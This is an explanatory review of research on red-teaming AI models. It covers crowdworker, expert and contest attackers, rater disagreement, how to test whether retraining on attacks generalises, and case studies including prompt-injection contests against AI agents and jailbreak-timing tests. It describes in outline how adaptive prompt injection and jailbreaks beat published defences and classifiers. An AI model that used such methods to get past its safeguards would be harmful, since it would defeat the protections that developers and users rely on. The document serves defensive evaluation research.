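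Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of these conversations with samples from Anthropic's crowdworkers, from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, and from ordinary users who had flagged a chatbot's behaviour. They sorted all the samples into 20 clusters by similarity. The table combines some of the clusters.

| Subject | Anthropic crowdworkers | DEF CON contest | STAR | Flagged by ordinary users |
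|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and other malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Gender and race bias | 6% | 3% | 42% | 4% |
| Passwords and personal data | 3% | 25% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Advice, software and images | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1% | 44% |

Each red team concentrated on a different subject, and all three almost ignored the subjects that users flagged most. Users may have flagged many replies on those subjects for being unhelpful, so the red teams probably missed fewer dangerous failures than this gap suggests. The conversations also involved different chatbots, whose reply styles could have affected the clusters.

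Assigning topics clearly moved STAR's attacks to the subjects the researchers cared about, but there is less evidence that it widened coverage. Weidinger and colleagues conclude only that open instructions did not produce broader coverage than detailed ones, and they did not randomly assign people to one or the other.

### Crowdworkers, experts and competitions

Hiring cheaper attackers may save a developer only a small part of the budget. Ganguli and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, or about $1.50 per attack and $4.40 per attack that the worker considered successful, but engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

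Some of these workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether they could judge the answers. How frightening a reply sounds may not show whether it contains usable instructions. Specialists can tell, but Weidinger and colleagues warn that detailed task instructions may stop them from using their expertise, and suggest assigning topics only as starting points.

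Expert time costs much more. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that seven specialists were paid a total of about $20,000 for 144 hours of work, or $139 an hour. They made 2,894 attempts to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions, and 386 succeeded against at least one model. Each success cost about $52, nearly 12 times as much as in Anthropic's project. Most of this difference could be due to the targets, since the crowdworkers attacked the much weaker chatbots of 2021 and 2022.

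Public competitions attract many people of widely varying skill. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), most submissions may come from inexperienced entrants and people who send the same thing repeatedly. A low average success rate can therefore hide a few very good attackers. Some entrants may not be attacking at all. Cunningham and colleagues left users out of their count of attempts in Anthropic's bounty programme if the classifiers had refused at most 5% of their requests, because those users might have joined for other reasons.

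That programme gave everyone the same eight harmful questions and asked for a method that would get detailed answers to all of them. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. These rules encourage skilled people to look for powerful methods, but the resulting data cover few subjects. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, covered many subjects but missed the role-play method that the company's own staff found.

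### Who decides that a reply is unsafe?

Training turns a disputed label into a simple instruction to avoid or allow a reply. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured how much people disagree in *DICES Dataset*. They had 123 people in the United States rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings of each conversation.

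The raters' majority label differed from the label given by Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. A developer who trained on the majority's labels would treat as safe 105 conversations that the expert called unsafe. The experts are not necessarily right, though. They also write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels reflect its policy, which may differ from what users find harmful.

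Most projects use only three to five raters per conversation, so a label can depend on which raters are chosen. If 30% of people would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 22% of the time. Two identical replies could easily get opposite labels in the training data.

Some of the disagreement follows people's backgrounds. Weidinger and colleagues had members of the targeted group rate attacks on that group, and compared their ratings with those of outsiders. Members considered the hate speech rule broken in 50% of conversations, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Members objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

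The attackers' backgrounds made no clear difference to their success. People who wrote attacks targeting their own group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for people outside the group. In this study, diversity among raters changed the data more than diversity among attackers did. However, success rates can't show whether the two sets of attackers found different failures.

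When two raters were far apart, a third read their reasons and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three. Raters disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them, and whether a chatbot is at fault if the user tricked it. Overall agreement was still only 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The checking took 1,622 hours, slightly more than the 1,614 for the attacks.

Discarding disputed examples would make the labels look cleaner, but would also remove cases that only some groups recognise as harmful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their test set, which included examples only when several checkers agreed. All their workers were English speakers in the United States.

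### The effect on the people who do the work

Red teamers have to imagine harmful requests and then read the answers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares this work with content moderation, which has led to documented cases of post-traumatic stress disorder, but notes that there is little research on red teamers themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points to repeatedly playing malicious people as a strain specific to the job. It argues that employers should treat mental-health support as a matter of workplace safety.

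Ganguli and colleagues found that their workers generally enjoyed the task. They also surveyed the reviewers of the conversations, who reported few negative emotions. But the survey was optional and went out only after ten tasks, so it would have missed anyone who had already quit in distress.

Protecting workers can leave gaps in the data. Anthropic encouraged its crowdworkers to choose topics they could tolerate, and in a sample of the attacks, child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects. The workers' choices may explain part of this. DeepMind's data for Sparrow has a similar gap because the company deliberately collected fewer attacks about some distressing subjects.

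### Do automated attackers find the same failures?

Automated attackers could spare people some of this work, and they can now outperform people on particular tasks. *GPT-Red* (2026) tested OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a 2025 set of prompt-injection tasks. The researchers replaced the human-written attack in each task with one written by GPT-Red. Its average success rate was substantially higher than the human red teamers', although the researchers warn that this does not make it better in general.

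This result doesn't show that GPT-Red finds a wider range of failures. The researchers saw "strong diversity" in its attacks when they inspected them, but did not measure it against the diversity of human attacks. Comparing success rates per attempt would not show this either, because an automated attacker can make far more attempts. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the spread of attacks as well as their success rate, since reinforcement learning can make a model's output less varied.

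People also shape automated attacks by writing the instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 human and automated red-teaming projects and found that their instructions varied widely in length, subject and detail. They then rewrote instructions from five human projects, including those of Anthropic and Xu's team, and gave them to a language model that attacked five models, including itself. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not.

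There were only five original sets of instructions, so other differences between them could explain these gaps, and human attackers might respond differently. Even with automated attacks, the researchers had to read upsetting accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

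## How can one test whether a fix reaches new attacks?

A developer who has retrained a model on attacks can test the fix in five ways. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Replay the training attacks | The model has learned its training examples |
| Use other attacks from the same collection | The repair covers new examples from the same source |
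| Leave a whole attack method out of training, then test on it | The repair extends to at least one method missing from the training data |
| Have people attack the retrained model | These people, with the time they had, succeeded only at the measured rate |
| Have people attack who know the defence and adapt to it | The defence withstood informed attackers of a given skill and budget |

### Keeping some attacks out of training

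A model can pass a replay of the attacks it was trained on by memorising them. Testing it on held-back attacks prevents this only if they differ from the training attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of attacks in which every prompt made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. If a developer splits such a set at random, the test attacks will be almost the same as the training attacks. The researchers therefore built a version with 850 different requests.

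Even varied attacks can contain clues to their source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-back prompts from some of the same datasets, where guessing would score 0.5. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the score fell to 0.912. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often get the answer right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

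In a stricter test, the developer trains on all attack methods but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each method. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) treats the result of this test as the one that matters for deployment, and the ordinary held-back test as a measure of how well a detector fits its data. *Rapid Response* (2024) likewise scores each fix separately on familiar and unfamiliar variants of an attack.

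This test proves more when the missing method is very different from the others. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports nearly perfect detection of some missing types because similar ones were still in the training data. Removing the most common type, role play, also left the detector with the least training data, so a low score could partly reflect the smaller dataset. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from missing families, with no false alarms. But there were only four families, and all of them tried to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Although the result is good evidence that the detector would catch a new method of extracting those instructions, it is weak evidence that it would catch attacks with another purpose.

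### Letting people attack again

Stored attacks don't change after a repair, so the developer also has to let people attack the retrained model. It helps to keep an unchanged model for comparison, as Dinan and colleagues did with their original detector. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues had one group of workers try to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each of 20 rounds, while another group attacked a model that never changed. The workers' success rate fell against the retrained model and stayed roughly level against the unchanged one, so the fall is unlikely to be due to workers generally trying less hard.

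*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares new attacks with replayed ones. Forty red teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings for how much computation the model used before answering. The researchers randomised the order and did not tell the red teamers which setting they faced. The red teamers found 20 successful attacks at each setting. The researchers then tested each setting against the 80 attacks found at the other four.

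| Computation setting | Attacks from other settings that worked | Average attempts per new success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Replayed attacks worked about equally well at settings 4 and 5, but people needed about 40% more attempts on average to find a new attack at setting 5. These averages are rough because each comes from only 20 successes.

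The hardest test gives attackers a description of the defence. Security researchers normally assume attackers have this knowledge, so that a defence can't pass just because the attacker didn't know how it worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* applied this standard to 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the part of the study with human attackers, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. If the human attackers had failed, that would have shown only that the defences held against people with similar skill, time and tools.

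### Tests made from one model's failures

A test made of attacks that succeeded against one model is biased against that model, as the 2019 detectors' scores of zero showed. Suppose models A and B each mishandle 500 of 10,000 inputs, including 100 that both mishandle. On a test made of A's 500 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although they are equally reliable. The test also can't show how often A fails in use, because it leaves out the 9,500 inputs that A handled correctly.

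Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this effect with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used an algorithm to remove the questions that a chosen model found easy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered the questions with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45%. Filtering with a model usually lowered that model's rank by several places and never raised it. People had also disagreed more often about the answers to the remaining questions. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in test questions that people had written to fool a model, but had too few such datasets for a firm conclusion.

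Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that a new model can beat the old one on these tests by making different mistakes instead of fewer, because the tests contain no questions that would expose the new mistakes. The tests may also omit skills that the old model had already mastered. Bowman and Dahl preferred large, carefully labelled ordinary tests, but saw a place for occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system.

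Dynabench is a platform on which people write inputs to fool current models and other people check the results. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defended this approach against criticism, arguing that fixed tests soon become too easy, whereas people can keep writing new tests on Dynabench as models improve. They proposed targeting several models of different designs so that a test isn't tied to one model. They also recommended keeping the earlier rounds and any good fixed tests, in case new models fail on inputs that earlier models handled. They conceded that none of this guarantees a fair test of models that don't exist yet. *Dynatask* (2022) later let people create and revise such tests for any task.

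Renewing a test keeps it from becoming too easy, but each round still targets particular models. Dynabench's error rate partly avoids this problem because it divides confirmed failures by all submitted examples, including those the model got right. The rate ranged from 33% to 44% for the first four tasks. It measures how often people succeeded when trying to fool the model, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

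Another way to avoid the bias is to have people write the test without seeing any model's answers. Wallace and colleagues had eight researchers write 1,000 examples this way, then removed 21 that other people could not label reliably. No model in the study influenced the questions, so the test was fair to all of them.

### What can the numbers support?

In Xu and colleagues' test of chatbots, the system with a classifier trained on the new attacks gave 10 bad replies in 180 contexts, or 5.6%. The simplest formula for a 95% interval is

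p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n],

where p is the measured rate and n the number of contexts. It gives 5.6% ± 3.3 points, or 2.2% to 8.9%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate when failures are rare, gives 3.0% to 9.9%. Narrowing the margin to about one point either side would take roughly 2,000 contexts.

Both formulas assume the contexts are independent, but attacks by the same person or from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of attacks in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If the 180 contexts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 95 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 3.3 points to about 4.6.

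Suppose attackers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, approximates this upper bound as 3 ÷ n for samples larger than 30. The bound applies only to similar attackers using similar methods. Such a test can also miss very rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in a thousand independent prompts has a 59% chance of passing a test of 520 prompts without a failure.

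An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one independent attempt in this sense. Kaur calls counting them as 100 the most likely way to misuse such calculations in the tester's favour.

Attackers may also fail because they are not good enough to find the weakness. Kaur therefore recommends testing the attackers on a model known to have that weakness. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1). But if it broke the safe model 85% of the time, its failure would raise the odds by only 50% (0.15 ÷ 0.1).

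A success rate of 1% may still be too high. The chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K,

so a persistent attacker with a 1% chance each time has about a 63% chance within 100 attempts. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance. If 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, repeating a request that failed gains the attacker nothing.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method could succeed with any of 392 replies to each request, while the second had only one. In their own test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies more random. For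 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

The rate also depends on who or what judges whether an attack worked. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that automatic judges use different definitions, so one may count a reply as a success and another may not. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a true rate of 1% will appear as about 5.9%. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models are equally vulnerable and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each model.

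### Time and effort to the first failure

Once failures are rare, a short test may find none, whether or not a further fix has helped. The time people need to find a failure can still show progress. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, found that training on attacks raised the average time from 20 minutes to 44. When people had a tool that suggested word changes, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without the tool, the 95% intervals were 16 to 24 minutes before training and 31 to 67 after, so there was a clear improvement of uncertain size.

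The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares much stronger systems by how long experts need to break them. For biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took 40 times as long in the later of two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These were different systems, so the increase can't be credited to training on attacks alone. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, so an average over all harms could hide a serious weakness.

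Testers can compare the effort needed to break a model with the effort an attacker is likely to make. AISI has proposed using such estimates in a safety case, an argument that connects test results to a decision about releasing a system. But an average that leaves out people who gave up makes the model look easier to break than it is. The time to a first success is also a poor guide to how long later attackers will need if the first one publishes the method.

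### Why published attacks lose value

Developers may train a model on a published set of attacks, either deliberately or by collecting the prompts with other internet text. The set then no longer tests the model against new attacks. Rewording the prompts helps little if the model has learned the attack method from them. *The Attacker Moves Second* criticises researchers for testing new defences on old prompts that had worked against earlier models.

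Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. The sets would stay useful for longer, but outsiders could not check the questions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked one published set and found that many of its "harmful" requests were not harmful. Among ten requests about political activities, complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules in only one case.

### What should a report state?

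Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate published with the exact numbers of failures and trials. A harm rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or replies. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported failures on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but it had sampled five replies to each prompt. Readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 replies was harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

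For a reader to judge whether a repair reaches new attacks, a report should state at least:

- which of the five tests the developer ran, and whether the training data included any of the test attacks or close copies of them
- who attacked, what they knew about the defence, and how much time and which tools they had
- the numbers of attempts and successes in the same unit, the number of tries allowed for each request, and a 95% interval that allows for related attempts
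- who or what judged success, by what definition, and how often the judge was wrong on each model
- how the model did before retraining, against the same attackers
- how often each version refused harmless requests

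## How well do trained models withstand new human attacks?

Training on human-written attacks usually makes a model harder for people to fool, but it protects best against attacks like those in the training data and often only weakly against the ones people write next. The clearest evidence comes from classifiers, because researchers ran several break-and-fix rounds on them and kept the attacks from each round, as in the 2019 experiment on offensive messages. For the chatbots and agents of 2025 and 2026, most of the evidence comes from contests and government tests, which measure how often or how quickly people break a system but rarely isolate the effect of training on attacks.

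### Three rounds of attacks on a reading task

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people attack natural language inference models, which read a passage and a statement and decide whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. If the passage says that a museum opened in 1950, the statement that it opened in 1970 is incorrect, and the statement that it is popular is neither. The method of collection was the same as for offensive messages, although a wrong answer here harms nobody, and other people could check the right answer.

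The researchers gave each worker a passage and one of the three answers. The worker had to write a statement for which that answer was correct but the model would choose a different one. Workers saw the model's response immediately and could try up to five times per passage in round 1 and up to ten in later rounds.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
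| Statements confirmed to have fooled the model | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average time per confirmed attack | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |

Training on attacks explains only part of the fall between rounds 1 and 2. The researchers also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger network of the same family, added another ordinary dataset, and picked at random from several copies of the model at each turn. Less changed before round 3. They kept RoBERTa and added about 45,000 examples from round 2 to its training data, most of which the earlier model had answered correctly. They also introduced passages from news, fiction and other sources in round 3, so the fairest comparison is on Wikipedia passages, where the attackers' success rate fell only modestly, from 8.1% to 6.9%, despite so much extra data.

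Nie and colleagues also trained BERT on different numbers of rounds, so the stored attacks allow a cleaner comparison. The next table shows BERT's accuracy on test attacks that were not in the training data. Random guessing would be 33% accurate.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
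| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

The zero is another selection effect, since workers wrote the round 1 attacks to beat this model. Nobody was attacking BERT in rounds 2 and 3, so the last two columns are a fairer test. In each column, adding attacks from the same round to the training data raised accuracy by about 13 points, while adding attacks from the round before raised it by only about four. After training on two rounds of attacks, BERT did no better than guessing on the third.

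BERT had not simply learned the habits of particular writers. After training on all three rounds, it scored 50.5% on the full set of test attacks and 46.3% on those by people who wrote none of the training data. Nie and colleagues consider such differences negligible.

It is less clear that the models learned to do the task. RoBERTa, trained on all the data, scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. A version given only the statements, without the passages, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nobody can properly judge a statement without its passage, so clues in the wording could explain most of RoBERTa's performance on these rounds. Nie and colleagues suggest that the test attacks were too hard for the models of the time.

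Attacks were still better training data than ordinary examples. When the researchers replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary data with an equal number of examples from the attack rounds, its accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.9% on round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% on round 3.

### Four rounds against a hate-speech detector

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used 20 trained annotators instead of a crowd. The annotators wrote about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds, some hateful and some not, and tried to make a detector mislabel them. The first detector had trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. The share of entries that fooled that round's detector fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in rounds 2, 3 and 4.

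The first drop is hard to interpret because the task changed. From round 2 on, half the entries were other entries slightly rewritten to reverse the correct label, and annotators wrote these without seeing the detector's response. Vidgen and colleagues argue that the falling rates understate the detector's improvement, because annotators became more skilled and wrote harder entries, but the original detector's scores don't support this. The table gives F1 averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes.

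| Detector | Round 1 entries | Round 2 entries | Round 3 entries | Round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The original detector did better on the later entries than on the earlier ones, the opposite of the pattern in the 2019 experiment.

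Training a detector on round 1 doubled its score on other round 1 entries and helped somewhat on round 2, but did not help on rounds 3 and 4. Adding round 2 to the training data raised the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by about 14 points each. A detector trained on round 2 alone did better on round 4 than one trained on round 4 alone (74.9 against 69.6).

Round 2 was the first to include the paired rewrites, and its annotators also worked from a list of weaknesses that earlier research had found in such detectors. Either change could explain why its entries were so useful. But rounds 3 and 4 also contained paired rewrites, so in this respect their entries were similar to those in round 2. Adding round 3 raised the score on round 4 by only about one more point and barely changed the annotators' success rate.

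With so few annotators, the detector could also learn their personal habits. Vidgen and colleagues noticed in round 2 that scores dropped substantially on entries by people who had written none of the training data. They therefore had such people write about half of every test set, and the scores in the table come from these test sets.

The detector's accuracy also rose on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 entries that tests for 29 abilities, such as recognising when someone quotes hate speech to condemn it. Accuracy went from 60% for the original detector to 95% for the last one. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that this test was not fully independent, because the list given to annotators in round 2 covered similar weaknesses.

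### Getting more from the same attacks

Most developers can run only a few rounds, so they need to know how much protection one round provides against the next. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, using the attacks from *Adversarial NLI*. They trained their own copy of BERT-Large, the same kind of model that workers had attacked in round 1, and counted only attacks whose answers people had verified. The table gives the attack success rate.

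| Test attacks | Before training on attacks | After training on round 1 | After training on rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 78% | 56% | 47% |
| Round 2 | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| Round 3 | 71% | 71% | 62% |

Training on round 1 attacks lowered the success rate of similar attacks by 22 percentage points and of round 2 attacks by six, but did not lower that of round 3 attacks. Adding round 2 attacks to the training data lowered the success rate of all three rounds by nine points. As with the hate-speech detector, the second round of attacks helped more against later rounds than the first had. Even so, most attacks from rounds 2 and 3 still worked.

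The researchers then tried to make the round 1 attacks more useful by having a language model, T5, write imitations of them. In one version, T5 learned to write a statement in the attackers' style for a given passage and answer. In the other, a small classifier also steered T5's word choice toward statements for which that answer was right. This second version mostly recombined phrases from the human attacks. They chose T5 because it was about as good at the task as BERT-Large, so any improvement would come from the imitations and not from a better model's knowledge.

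For comparison, they also trained BERT on attacks made by algorithms that swap words in existing examples, and on imitations of ordinary examples. The next table shows the accuracy of these models, all of which were also trained on the human attacks from round 1. Guessing would again score 33%.

| Added to the round 1 attacks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
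| Word substitution (TextFooler) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Word substitution (BERT-Attack) | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Steered imitations of ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Imitations of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitations of human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on machine-written imitations of human attacks raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points on rounds 2 and 3. Word substitution lowered accuracy on round 2 and added at most two points on round 3. Imitations of ordinary examples helped much less than imitations of attacks, so the benefit did not come just from more machine-written text. The best models still got 57% of round 2 and 60% of round 3 wrong.

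An attack's success rate poorly predicted its value as training data. TextFooler's attacks fooled the models at least 94% of the time, more often than any other kind, but training on them made the model worse on two of the three rounds. Accurate labels did not guarantee useful examples either. When Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples of each kind, 51% of TextFooler's had the right label. Only 39% of the unsteered imitations did, yet they helped far more. The researchers found these results surprising and could not explain them.

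The method worked with far fewer than the roughly 16,900 human examples from round 1. The unsteered version reached 36.5% on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3 with 1,024 examples to imitate, but brought no improvement on either round with 100.

The gains were much smaller for hate speech. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, steered imitations of round 2 raised the score from 0.78 to 0.80 on round 3 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round 4. These gains are about as large as the measurement uncertainty. Unsteered imitations brought no gain on either round.

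No one wrote new attacks against the improved models. The attacks from rounds 2 and 3 were not in the training data, but workers had written them years earlier to beat other models. Someone who could experiment with the improved BERT might well find attacks that work more often.

### A filter with almost no failures

Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did have people attack the retrained model. Their 2022 project also had a much stricter goal than the others, a system that practically never failed. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next one, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. These injuries stood in for catastrophes that a future AI system would have to avoid every time.

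The researchers set this filter to reject any continuation that it rated as having more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This discarded roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, but the language model could always propose another, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

The training attacks came from three sources. Contractors wrote attacks by hand. OpenAI's GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier let through. Finally, contractors rewrote examples with a tool that marked the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The three sources added about 19,000 training examples, many of which people had judged harmless.

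This training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. In eight hours without the tool, a contractor would find about 11 failures instead of 24. In the larger test, in which everyone used the tool, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier each day without revealing which one. This makes it unlikely that the most skilled contractors were matched with the weaker classifiers by chance.

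Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of the remaining failures were therefore old weaknesses that the training had missed, rather than new ones it had created. The later classifiers' failures also seemed less blatant. One researcher graded the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each attack had beaten, and generally gave lower grades to attacks on the later ones. But the researchers could still produce more blatant failures than the contractors did.

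On ordinary stories, the training made no visible difference. Among about 100,000 test continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Failures were so rare that even a test of this size couldn't have detected a moderate change in either direction.

The Redwood team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its goal, and regretted that its first public account had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tool to find another blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The classifier also depended on its very low cut-off to catch attacks made with the tool. When the team tried an ordinary cut-off of 50%, the classifier let through more than 99% of held-out attacks of this kind.

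The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, the longer search times are evidence of protection against those contractors' methods, but little evidence of protection against other attackers. Still, the team did not conclude that the approach was hopeless. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting the final attacks, and thought that frequent retraining would have forced contractors to drop tactics they kept reusing.

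### Published defences in a public contest

Language models have improved greatly since these experiments, and people now attack them for different purposes. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking AI agents built on models such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. They used prompt injection to try to make an agent do something its user had not requested.

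The contest tested five of the study's 12 defences. Two of these, Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard, were classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they resemble the safety classifiers in the dialogue experiments. For each defence, the organisers set the same task with and without it, and did not tell entrants that a defence might be present.

For the two trained detectors, this gave 12 comparisons across different models. The share of successful submissions was higher with the detector in nine, lower in one and the same in two. A detector that blocks attacks is unlikely to help attackers, so the differences probably reflect who attempted each challenge and how much practice they had. The contest is therefore a poor measure of a detector's exact effect, but its results show no sign that either detector made the task harder for people.

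The success rate per submission ranged from 0% to 44% across the contest, but entrants made so many attempts that they eventually beat every challenge. A version of GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request had one of the lowest rates, 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 independent submissions would have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

The study also compared people with an automated attacker that used a language model to revise its attempts. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both had faced, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the automated attacker had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker. A small red team may therefore miss many failures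 that a large crowd would find.

The study's most direct evidence on training comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. The table compares it with the original model.

| Measure | Original Llama 3.3 | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success of the automated attacker | 100% | 96% |
| Median tries before the automated attacker's first success | 14 | 37 |

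The training stopped six out of seven otherwise successful attacks when the attack was fixed, but almost none when the attacker could adapt, although each success took more than twice as many tries. Both the training attacks and the attacker were automated, so these figures don't show how well training on human-written attacks would have worked against human attackers.

The researchers also attacked two other defences that relied on training with attacks. Their automated attacker succeeded in every case they tried against both Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. They conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise to attackers who adapt.

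### Recent commercial systems

The largest increases in the effort needed to break a system come from tests of commercial models, whose developers combine training with other safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of government testing. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. This 40-fold increase is far larger than the doubling that Ziegler and colleagues measured.

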